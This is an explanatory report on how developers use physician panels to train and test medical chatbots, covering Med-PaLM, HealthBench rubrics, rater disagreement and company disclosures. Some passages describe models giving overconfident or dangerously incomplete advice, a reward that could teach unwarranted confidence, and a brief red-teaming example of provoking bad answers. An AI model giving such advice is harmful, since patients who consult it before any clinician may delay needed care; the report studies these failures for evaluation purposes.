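# Training AI models with physicians to answer medical questions: accuracy, uncertainty and whether the gains generalise

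## Background: medical questions, chatbots and the role of physicians

A medical chatbot is a language model (a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time) used to answer questions about health. Its users include patients, their relatives and clinicians who want a second opinion. Developers, the companies that build these models, recruit physicians to review answers, write better ones and set the criteria for marking them. They then use that work to train and test the models. A developer's physician panel is the group of physicians it recruits for this work. Health is now among the most common topics people ask chatbots about, so it matters more how much a panel improves the answers and whether the improvement carries over to questions the panel never saw.

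The task is to write an answer in free text, which differs from sitting a medical exam. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both kinds of question. One exam question describes a 65-year-old man with hypertension, lists his drugs, pulse and blood pressure, mentions a heart murmur, and offers five possible causes to pick from. A question that people type into a search engine reads, in full, "Is blood in phlegm serious?" It doesn't give the person's age or medical history, the amount of blood, or any answers to choose from. The exam writer decided which facts mattered and made sure that one answer was best. Nobody has done this for the search question, so a good reply may have to start by asking for the missing facts.

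Clinicians' questions contain more detail, but they also differ from exam questions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and kept the gaps and distracting details of the originals. They report that 66% of American physicians use language models.

### How many people ask

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes the largest figures. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), posted on 18 June, reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT questions about health and wellness. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), posted on 23 July, reported more than 300 million. The increase probably took longer than the five weeks between those posts, because the 230 million figure had already appeared on 7 January in the company's *Introducing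 ChatGPT Health* (2026), and the June post most likely repeated it. All of these figures are OpenAI's own counts of its traffic.

Outside researchers also find heavy use. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, tens of thousands of people in the United States shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from the year to June 2026. About 10% were mainly about health and medicine, the largest of 28 subjects. A broader count that included emotional support reached 22%. These people volunteered, so they may not be typical. For the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) instead surveyed 3,488 adults and weighted the results to represent the country. They found that 34% use chatbots for health, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

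The 15% who consult the chatbot before any clinician are the group to worry about, because if it wrongly tells them to wait, there may be no clinician to correct it. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that the cost of care and trouble getting it drive many users to AI, especially younger ones, so some of them presumably can't easily check an answer with a doctor. Only 5% of the health users in the Pew survey called the information unhelpful, but this doesn't show that the answers were accurate or complete, because they may not know what was left out.

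### How a model learns to answer

Training a model to handle the question about blood in phlegm well usually takes three stages, and physicians have little part in the first.

That stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. After each prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. PaLM, the Google model behind the early medical work, had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia, computer code and social media. That text includes a good deal of medicine, but the model has only learned to continue text. After "Is blood in phlegm serious?" it might produce a paragraph from a hospital leaflet, a stranger's guess from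 a forum, or more questions, since any of these can follow such a sentence on the web.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model questions paired with good answers, and the same procedure makes the words of each answer more probable after its question. For the phlegm question, a physician might write that a few streaks of blood during a chest infection are common but a doctor should still check them, and that more blood than that, or any trouble breathing, means going to hospital at once. The physician might also ask how long it has been going on. The model learns a manner of answering as well as facts from many such pairs. The method has two drawbacks. Somebody has to write every example, and the training gives roughly equal weight to every word, so it penalises the model about as much for failing to reproduce the warning about breathing as for failing to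 reproduce a pleasantry.

Reinforcement learning addresses the second drawback by scoring whole answers. The model writes several of its own answers to a question, and a scoring procedure gives each a number, called the reward. For example, four answers might score 2, 3, 3 and 8, with only the last mentioning trouble breathing. The average is 4. In a common version of the method, the developer's software then adjusts the model's weights to make the fourth answer more probable and the other three less probable, in proportion to their distance from the average. Over thousands of questions, the model becomes more likely to give whatever kind of answer scores well.

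At this stage, physicians no longer have to write answers, only to supply the judgments on which the model's score is based. They may compare pairs of answers, which the developer uses to train a second model (a reward model) to predict their preferences, or they may list what a good answer must contain. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes one medical model, MedicalGPT, that went through the full sequence: more pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, a reward model, then reinforcement learning. The model being trained receives only the score. If naming a serious disease earns points and admitting doubt earns none, the model will learn to name serious diseases with confidence, even if the physicians think it shouldn't.

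### From exam scores to physicians' judgment

For some years researchers measured medical models mostly by their exam scores, which rose fast. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* tracks scores on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. BioMedLM, a model trained on biomedical papers, got 50.3% in December 2022. Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in June 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above 90%. By late 2026 the strongest of the twelve models in *From Small to Large* (2026) had passed the human-expert baseline.

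It is less clear what those scores measure. *From Small to Large* also tested the models without the answer choices, and concluded that a substantial part of the multiple-choice score comes from using the choices, either to rule out implausible ones or to recognise the right one. Given only the four choices, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions, which would be hard to do without having seen some of them before. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) cites a comparison by Singh and colleagues in which accuracy fell by an average of 39.4% for models and 22.3% for humans when they had to write an answer instead of picking one. Part of the models' drop therefore reflects the harder format, but the excess over the human drop is a reason for caution about treating exam scores as a measure of medical competence.

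Singhal and colleagues at Google had found the same gap early on. Their starting model, Flan-PaLM, scored 67.6% on MedQA, about 17 points above the previous best, but clinicians who read its free-text answers to ordinary health questions judged only 61.9% of them to agree with the scientific consensus. So the team asked five clinicians to write exemplary answers. The clinicians dropped questions they felt unable to answer ideally, for instance because the necessary information wasn't known, which left 65 examples. Fine-tuning the whole model would have cost too much, so the team froze its weights and trained only a short block of numbers that goes in front of every question and steers the output. They named the resulting model Med-PaLM.

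To test Med-PaLM, researchers took 140 questions that were not among its training examples and collected answers from Med-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and a panel of clinicians. Nine other clinicians then rated the answers without knowing where each came from.

| Clinicians' verdict (% of answers) | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
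| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Omits important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |

Sixty-five examples are too few to teach a model much medicine, so the most likely explanation for the gains is that Flan-PaLM had already learned most of the knowledge in pretraining and the clinicians' answers changed how it used that knowledge. However, the test was small, only one clinician rated each answer, and the lay raters were less impressed than the clinicians. The lay raters found 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 91.1% of the clinicians' answers.

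Developers have moved on from Med-PaLM and its method, which used a trained prefix, a few dozen examples and five clinicians. They now apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the model itself and use panels of hundreds of clinicians. Free-text answers are slow to mark because experts have to read them, and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) points out that using a language model automates only part of the marking, since medicine still needs expert oversight. As a compromise, physicians now usually write a checklist for each question and a language model marks answers against it, as in OpenAI's HealthBench test.

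### True, incomplete and dangerous

A short answer to the question about phlegm is "Blood in phlegm often comes from a chest infection such as bronchitis, and small streaks usually clear up as the infection does."

Both statements are true, so the answer gets full marks for factuality, the degree to which an answer's statements are true. But it does very badly on comprehensiveness, the degree to which it contains everything the person needed to be told. It doesn't say that heavier bleeding, chest pain or trouble breathing calls for emergency care, ask whether the person takes blood thinners, or give a long-time smoker a reason to have the lungs checked for cancer. Someone with a clot in the lung, which can also produce bloodstained phlegm, could read this answer and put off seeking care.

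An answer can also cover every cause and warning sign but get a drug dose wrong. Training that fixes one fault may not fix the other, as the bottom two rows of the Med-PaLM table show. Omissions fell by two thirds, while incorrect content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%. On 140 questions, that rise is about four answers, so it may be noise. It is safer to conclude that the clinicians' examples did not visibly reduce incorrect content, which remained far more common than in the clinicians' own answers (1.4%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the model to write longer answers, which omit less but give more room for mistakes.

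More recent evidence suggests that omission is the larger danger, at least for clinicians' questions. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions across their 100 cases, from ordering a urine test to starting an antibiotic, by how far the benefit of each outweighed the harm. The team then checked which of these actions each AI system recommended. Depending on the system, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even the worst system did better than taking no action, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. These are estimates of potential harm, since no patient was treated on the advice.

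A developer's factuality figures can miss this kind of error. OpenAI monitors its health traffic for possible factual problems and reported in June 2026 that the rate of answers with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That is good news, though the post doesn't give the starting rate. But a check of this sort would not flag the answer about bronchitis, because it contains no false statement.

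### What to ask a developer

Most developers' claims about medical accuracy come down to some physicians, some training and a score. Three questions help to sort them out.

"Working with physicians" can mean that physicians wrote answers for the model to imitate, that their judgments set the reward during training, or that they graded a finished model. Grading alone measures how good the model is without changing it.

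When a model is unsure, it might ask for a missing fact, give its best answer with the doubt stated, send the person to a doctor, or answer with unwarranted confidence. Its response depends partly on the examples the panel chose to show it. Med-PaLM's clinicians discarded questions they couldn't answer ideally. This was a sensible way to get clean examples, but it left the model with few examples of cases where an honest physician would have said "I don't know".

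In OpenAI's June 2026 comparison, physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. This is a large change from three years earlier, when physicians outscored Med-PaLM on most measures. However, OpenAI designed and ran this test of its own model, and the test compared written answers without measuring what happened to the people who read them.

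## Choosing the physicians and deciding what they do

In OpenAI's June 2026 comparison, some physicians wrote answers and others judged them. Developers can also ask physicians to do several other kinds of work, and can use the results to train a model, test it, or both.

### The jobs a panel can do

| Job | Use in training | Use in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Write questions | Questions for the model to practise on | Questions the model has never seen |
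| Write ideal answers | Examples to imitate | A human standard for comparison |
| Edit the model's drafts | Corrected examples, each paired with a worse version | A record of what needed fixing |
| Rank answers | Preferences for a reward model to learn | A verdict on which of two models is better |
| Write criteria | A reward for each answer | A score for each answer |
| Attack the model | Failures to train against | Evidence of how the model can fail |

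Privacy promises prevent even developers with millions of users from using some of those users' conversations. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on medical records that users connect to ChatGPT, or on conversations that draw on them. Physicians can write realistic substitutes and add rare but dangerous cases. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's physician network, told reporters that tests need situations that are "ambiguous and messy and noisy and underspecified", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

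Clinicians helped improve Med-PaLM in 2023 by writing ideal answers, but this method may suit today's models less well. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers beat the physicians' own, so training a model to imitate answers like the physicians' could make it worse, at least on the kinds of question where it was already ahead.

Editing avoids this problem, because the physician starts from the model's draft and changes only what is wrong. But a fluent draft may influence the physician's judgment. A physician correcting the short answer about bronchitis might check its two statements, find both true, and not notice the missing warning about heavier bleeding. It therefore seems wise to ask physicians to list what an answer needs before they see the draft.

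Ranking is quick, and a physician who puts four answers in order has compared six pairs, all of which can train a reward model. But a ranking doesn't show why the physician preferred one answer to another, and the best of four answers may still be dangerous. Criteria take longer to write, but a grader (a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion) can then apply them to thousands of answers without further help from the physician.

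Red teaming means trying to provoke a bad answer from the model, for instance by insisting that blood in the phlegm is harmless and asking only for a cough syrup. It finds faults well but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports tests on mental health conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

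A held-out test uses only questions kept out of training, and it is better to reserve some physicians for testing too. If the physicians whose criteria set the reward also grade the finished model, a high score may show only that the model has learned their preferences. Physicians reserved for testing will still share some habits with the others if the developer recruited and briefed everyone in the same way.

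### What developers disclose

OpenAI discloses the most. By June 2026, it counted more than 260 physicians in its network, across 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 medical specialties. They had reviewed more than 700,000 responses, up from the 600,000 OpenAI reported in January. That is about 100,000 more in a little over five months, or one every two or three minutes, day and night. The total averages roughly 2,700 reviews per physician. At ten minutes each, that would be 450 hours of work, so either many of these physicians spend a lot of time on reviews or most reviews are quick.

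It is less clear how much of this work trains the models. In its June account, OpenAI describes the reviews as a source of rubrics and other criteria for measuring responses. In *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare*, OpenAI (2026) went further, writing that physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training". That could mean that physicians' ratings set the reward, or that engineers read the feedback and changed something. In July, executives told reporters that the physicians help to train the health features as well as evaluate them, according to Fierce Healthcare.

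OpenAI was more specific about mental health. It reported in 2025 that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had done one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and advising on the general approach. The ratings were clearly a test, in which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The ideal responses seem to be training material, but OpenAI didn't say how many there were or confirm that it trained on them.

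Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the technical announcement of its new model, reports that more than 1,000 physicians helped to "curate training data" for more factual and comprehensive answers. Meta's newsroom post of the same day, which has the same main title, mentions "a team of physicians" without giving a number. Meta doesn't describe any role for physicians in testing the model. "Curate" usually means choosing from existing material, though Meta may have meant writing or correcting as well. The description would fit physicians who each approved twenty web articles or who each spent months writing answers. The announcement doesn't include an ablation, a comparison of the same model trained with and without one ingredient, so readers can't tell how much the physicians' data improved the answers.

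Microsoft describes its panel as advisers. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Gross, Hames and colleagues announced a health assistant that the company's clinical team had developed with advice from more than 230 outside physicians in more than 24 countries. The panel had grown to more than 250 by the time Microsoft opened the product to subscribers in a later post, *Copilot Health*. These physicians contribute medical guidance, safety feedback and "real-world perspective", and Fortune (2026) described their part as safety and clinical review. Microsoft doesn't claim to have trained a model on their work, so the panel may have improved the product's sources, warnings and instructions without affecting the underlying model's weights.

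Anthropic named no physician panel when it launched its healthcare products in January 2026. Its launch post, *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*, attributed Claude's progress mainly to improvements in its general intelligence and cited scores on medical calculations and simulated clinical tasks as evidence. But Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency* mentioned models trained specifically for healthcare, so physicians may have had a role that the launch post left out.

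Google used a much smaller panel for Med-PaLM, but its paper reports how many clinicians wrote training examples, how many others rated the answers, and how much each group did. None of the four companies' announcements from 2025 and 2026 gives all of this information. They also don't explain how each company chose its physicians (beyond OpenAI's remark that they are licensed), what it paid them or what written instructions it gave them. These details affect the results, because payment per item rewards speed and an instruction to "prefer the safer answer" could teach a model to send people to hospital unnecessarily. Of the four companies, only OpenAI says in these announcements how often its experts disagreed.

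### Choosing the members

The right mix of specialists and generalists depends on the questions. The NOHARM benchmark relied on 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, according to Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*. That mix suited a test built from doctors' requests for specialist advice.

The public asks about more ordinary things. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with physician-written rubrics, gives some idea of the range of questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used a language model to sort the conversations by specialty. Family medicine and internal medicine together accounted for 41%, and emergency medicine for another 11.5%.

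For such questions, a generalist has the advantage of seeing many coughs that turn out to be harmless. A lung specialist mostly sees patients whom another doctor already considered worrying, and might recommend hospital too readily. But the specialist is more likely to spot an outdated treatment. It therefore makes sense for generalists to judge how urgent a problem is and for specialists to check statements about their own field. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they marked cases within their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

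Physicians from different countries know different things about the places where users live. A doctor in Lagos will think of malaria when someone reports a fever, while a doctor in Oslo may not unless the person has travelled. Emergency numbers, drug brand names and the rules on buying antibiotics also vary by country. In OpenAI's June comparison, physicians faulted GPT-5.5 Instant's answers less often than physician-written ones for failing to fit the local healthcare system. One possible reason is that a physician who knows one system well may know little about the user's.

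OpenAI's panel is international, but its coverage of each country is thin. It has 260 physicians spread over 60 countries, or about four per country. The panel covers 26 specialties, so most countries must lack most of them, unless many of the physicians have worked in several countries. Languages present the same problem. If only one member reads Amharic, no other member can check that person's judgment of an Amharic answer, and a translation may hide a confusing phrase that a native speaker would notice.

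None of the companies' announcements mentions nurses or pharmacists on its panel, though OpenAI counts psychologists in its wider network, and its "primary care practitioners" might include nurse practitioners. Leaving out nurses and pharmacists seems a mistake for some questions. Nurses staff many telephone advice lines, where callers describe new symptoms much as they would to a chatbot, and pharmacists are trained to catch wrong doses and dangerous combinations of drugs.

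Patients can judge whether they understood an answer and knew what to do next, though they usually can't tell whether a dose is right. Lay raters found Med-PaLM's answers less helpful than clinicians' answers, a gap that a panel of doctors might not have noticed. Microsoft asked organisations of patients, caregivers and older adults to help shape Copilot Health. Such organisations can advise on what a product should do, but Microsoft doesn't report having had individual patients mark hundreds of answers.

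### Measuring disagreement

The members of any panel will disagree. When experts judged OpenAI's mental health responses as desirable or undesirable, two experts gave the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. This figure, called raw agreement, includes agreement by chance, and two people who never read the responses would also agree fairly often.

Suppose two physicians each decide whether 100 answers pass a criterion, such as telling the user when to seek emergency care. The table gives their verdicts on two batches of answers.

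| Verdict | Batch with mostly good answers | Batch with half good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians pass the answer | 66 | 39 |
| Only physician A passes it | 11 | 11 |
| Only physician B passes it | 11 | 11 |
| Both physicians fail it | 12 | 39 |
| Raw agreement | 78% | 78% |

In the first batch, each physician passes 77 answers out of 100. If both handed out their passes at random, they would both pass an answer 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% of the time and both fail it 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3% of the time. So they would agree on 64.6% of answers by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the physicians actually covered:

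kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first batch, kappa is (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.38. In the second batch, each physician passes half the answers, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Although the physicians agree on 78 answers in both batches, their agreement on the second is better evidence that they are applying the same standard.

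OpenAI's 71% to 77% agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of responses the experts found desirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if that share was half, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if it was 80%, and reliability that low would be a poor basis for training. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't give the share alongside it.

More is known about HealthBench, because OpenAI released the physicians' individual verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of them, from 186 physicians who judged whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians judged that it did 77% of the time, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If two equally strict physicians judged every case, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.36. Such disagreement isn't unusual in medicine. The same paper cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the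 reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time for one borderline category. It also cites trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

Kappa can be low even when physicians agree on almost every answer, which matters for safety. Suppose two physicians each pass 95 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 94. Kappa is only 0.37, because two markers who pass nearly everything would agree on most answers by chance. But the low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which answers to fail. Of the eight that at least one physician failed, both failed only two. A developer should report raw agreement and kappa together, and count separately how often physicians agree that an answer is dangerous.

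### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found little evidence that physicians disagree because some are stricter than others. Differences in strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between the criteria accounted for another 15.8% of the variation, since some are easier to meet.

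The two researchers treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgment. This seems too pessimistic, because their calculation doesn't separate that noise from real differences in quality between the answers, which two physicians may well agree on. The figures do show that a developer can't fix much of the disagreement by finding the harsh markers and dropping them.

Physicians labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. Markers disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked important facts or was ambiguously worded, but in only 13.4% when medicine had no settled answer. The second figure is almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. This may be because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should say so. But if someone asks "Is blood in phlegm serious?" without giving details, one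 marker may picture a student with a cold and another a retired smoker, and they will want different answers.

A developer can therefore remove some disagreement by having the physician who writes the question state the person's age and history, or by having the criterion reward asking for them. The gain would probably be modest, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some questions should also stay incomplete, because real users leave facts out and a test has to include such cases. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, on the HealthBench theme about asking users for missing context, so panels are least reliable on a skill that chatbots particularly need.

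Some of the rest may come from physicians disagreeing with themselves. In another biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline slide twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, so the size of this effect there is unknown. A developer could measure it cheaply by giving each physician a few of the same items again some weeks later.

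### Settling a disagreement

The simplest method is a majority vote, which needs an odd number of votes. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two markers, so nearly every disagreement was a tie. If three physicians are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and with five physicians this rises to about 94%. These figures assume that each question has a right answer and that the physicians make their mistakes independently. Physicians who trained on the same textbooks may make the same mistakes, and then extra votes help less.

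A developer with a budget of 3,000 reviews can have one physician judge each of 3,000 answers, or three physicians judge each of 1,000. Covering more answers is often better for training, because occasional wrong verdicts partly cancel out over many examples. Test questions need at least three physicians each, because a wrong verdict there penalises every model that gets the question right. A developer that can't afford three physicians throughout could still have several judge a random sample, which is enough to estimate how often they disagree.

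In adjudication, another physician, usually a senior one, sees both verdicts with the reasons and decides between them, or the original two discuss the case until they agree. This works best for facts. If one physician accepts a dose of paracetamol and the other calls it too high, someone can look up the correct dose rather than vote. Adjudication also exposes vague criteria, because the two physicians may find that they interpreted the same words differently. However, it is expensive, and it can give one senior physician so much influence that the model learns that person's habits.

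A third approach is to keep the disagreement. Suppose six of ten physicians would tell a person with bloody phlegm to see a doctor this week, and four would say today. A majority vote records "this week" and marks "today" as an error. A developer could instead record the split and give partial credit to both answers, in training or in a test. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the spread of verdicts in tests, because it distinguishes a model that is wrong from one that matches the minority. They also suggest reporting separate scores for cases where physicians agree and cases where they don't.

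This approach requires enough physicians per case for the split in their opinions to be informative, and two are too few. It also preserves careless errors along with honest differences of opinion. The person with the phlegm still needs one piece of advice, so the developer has to decide how cautious the model should be.

These methods work well in combination. Adjudication suits questions of fact, and keeping the split suits differences in how much risk physicians will accept. A majority vote is adequate for large volumes of low-stakes material. Whatever the method, if any physician calls an answer dangerous, it seems worth having another look at it before a majority overrules the warning, because the dissenter may be the only one who noticed, for example, that the user takes blood thinners.

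### How much a large panel is worth

A large panel of physicians does have some advantages. Five clinicians couldn't have reviewed 700,000 responses or known how people get a prescription in 60 countries. A large panel also makes it less likely that one hospital's customs will shape the advice given to hundreds of millions of people.

Involving physicians may also make decisions about how cautious a chatbot should be more legitimate, since the public may reasonably prefer that physicians from many countries make them rather than a few engineers in California. Soskin Hicks told reporters that physicians "really do define what good looks like" at OpenAI. The strength of this argument depends on how much power the physicians have. If the company chooses the members, writes their instructions and decides which of their criteria to use, a long list of names lends it authority without limiting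 what it can do. The claim would be easier to believe if the company published the instructions and the cases in which it overruled its panel.

The number of physicians involved is weak evidence of accuracy. Med-PaLM improved with examples from only five clinicians, and 29 physicians were enough to build the NOHARM benchmark. The total can also include people who did very little. For example, HealthBench involved 262 physicians, but only 186 of them supplied the verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed.

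Judging from the HealthBench figures, collecting more opinions on each answer would probably help more than recruiting more physicians. The physicians differed little in overall strictness, so adding another hundred would barely change the average verdict. But two physicians looking at the same answer disagreed more than a fifth of the time, so a second or third opinion on that answer would often matter. Thirty physicians with overlapping assignments would cover fewer answers than a thousand who each judged different ones, but the developer could compare their opinions to detect mistakes and estimate how far to trust them.

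## Writing and scoring the marking criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known set of physician-written marking criteria. Other developers now report scores on it, and its design affects what those scores mean.

### What HealthBench contains

HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to give every conversation a rubric, a checklist of criteria that each add or subtract points. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

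Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The counts below come from *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' guide to an open-source version of the test.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits the advice to local conditions and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Handles ambiguous symptoms and changing evidence |
| Tailored communication | 919 | Matches the user's level of knowledge |
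| Context-seeking | 594 | Notices missing facts and asks for them |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognises emergencies and directs the user to care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Handles clinical notes and other records |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives the right amount of detail |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: completeness (39% of the criteria), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and following instructions (4%). The emphasis on completeness makes sense, since omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in clinicians' cases. But it also lets a model earn many points by including more information. OpenAI says its rubrics assess safety and appropriate escalation (sending people to care when they need it), but neither is an axis, so the axis scores don't measure how often a model's answers were dangerous.

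HealthBench has two subsets with their own scores. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations but uses only 34 criteria, all for important behaviours on which physicians agreed. Using only these criteria removes much of the disagreement between physicians, but also most of the detail about individual cases.

A separate test, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' work. It has 525 physician-written conversations about clinical consultations, documentation and research, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

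### Writing a usable criterion

Suppose a physician writes a single criterion for the question "Is blood in phlegm serious?" and makes it worth 10 points: "Gives appropriate safety advice and explains the likely causes." If an answer explains the causes well but gives no warning, the language model grading it has to award either all 10 points or none. The word "appropriate" also leaves the medical judgment to the grader, although the criteria were meant to let a physician make that judgment in advance. And because one score covers both parts, a warning that could save the person's life can't be given more weight than an explanation that is merely useful.

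The physician can repair the criterion by splitting it up, and can add a mistake that some answers are likely to make.

| Repaired criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that trouble breathing along with bloody phlegm needs emergency care | +10 |
| Asks whether the user takes blood thinners | +8 |
| Says that a chest infection is a common cause of small streaks of blood | +5 |
| Tells the user to take leftover antibiotics | −8 |

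Each criterion concerns one fact, and a careful reader with no medical training could decide whether an answer meets it. The points reflect how much harm the person could suffer if the answer gets that fact wrong.

Vague criteria are easy to write by accident. Inspect Evals illustrates the method with a woman who is nervous about starting insulin. One criterion, worth 7 points, is "Provides safety monitoring instructions". The sample answer deserves the points because it tells her when to check her blood sugar and which symptoms of low blood sugar to watch for. But a lenient grader might also give 7 points to an answer that only said "monitor your blood sugar carefully". If the criterion named the symptoms, a grader could tell the two answers apart.

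It also helps to put the correct answer in the criterion. A grader can apply "Gives a correct dose of paracetamol" only if it knows the dose, but it can apply "Says that a healthy adult should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours" by comparing the response with the criterion.

Splitting criteria has drawbacks. If a physician breaks one warning into five criteria and gives each full points, that warning counts five times in the score. Checking facts separately also doesn't test whether the answer works as a whole. An answer could contain every relevant fact and still leave a frightened person unsure what to do first. Physicians can partly address this with a criterion about order, such as "Puts the advice about emergency care before the explanation of causes".

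### Turning verdicts into a score

HealthBench divides the points that an answer earns by the positive points available:

score = points earned / total positive points in the rubric

Suppose an answer to the phlegm question gives the warning about breathing and mentions chest infections, but also tells the user to take leftover antibiotics. It earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. The rubric has 10 + 8 + 5 = 23 positive points, so the score is 7/23, or 30%. Without the advice about antibiotics, the score would be 15/23, or 65%.

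An answer that asks about blood thinners and mentions chest infections, but gives no warning about breathing, earns 13 of 23 points, or 57%. That is nearly twice as much as the answer with the bad advice about antibiotics. Many physicians would rank the two the other way round, since leaving out the warning could be fatal. A panel can catch this problem early by writing a few sample answers, ranking them and checking that the scores give the same order. Raising the warning to 20 points would correct the order here, giving 52% to the answer with the warning and 39% to the one without it.

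The test's overall score is the average of all conversation scores, weighted equally. A 5-point criterion is therefore worth 22% of a conversation's score if the rubric has 23 positive points, but 8% if it has 60. Physicians who write short rubrics thus give each criterion more influence on the overall score.

A single answer can score below zero if it makes several mistakes and does little right, but the scoring software raises any negative overall average to zero. A chart OpenAI published in 2025 shows its older model GPT-4o scoring 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, so the model's average before this adjustment may have been negative.

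### Checking the grader

OpenAI originally used one of its own models, GPT-4.1, as the grader. For each verdict, GPT-4.1 received the conversation, the model's answer and one criterion. Marking one model on the full test takes nearly 50,000 verdicts. Anthropic averaged five runs for Claude Opus 5, which means about 240,000 verdicts, far more than a panel could provide for every new model.

Researchers can check the grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same answers, using data that OpenAI released. No grader could match every physician, because two physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. A grader that matched both physicians whenever they agreed, and one of them whenever they disagreed, would match an individual physician's verdict about 89% of the time (77.5% plus half of 22.5%). A figure well above that would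 suggest a mistake in the comparison.

Luck inflates simple agreement here too, since a grader that passed everything would be right on about 77% of verdicts. HealthBench's check uses a stricter measure called macro F1. The F1 score for passes combines the share of the grader's passes that the physicians also passed with the share of the physicians' passes that the grader found. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for fails. A grader that passed everything would score 0.87 for passes and 0 for fails, so its macro F1 would be about 0.43.

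Inspect Evals ran this check on three small, cheap graders and found no statistically significant difference between them. It then used one of them, GPT-4o mini, to mark new answers from some of the models in OpenAI's original results. Each rerun covered 250 conversations.

| Model | Hard, original (%) | Hard, rerun (%) | Consensus, original (%) | Consensus, rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 8 | 18.0 | 92 | 79.9 |
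| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 20.5 | 88 | 78.2 |
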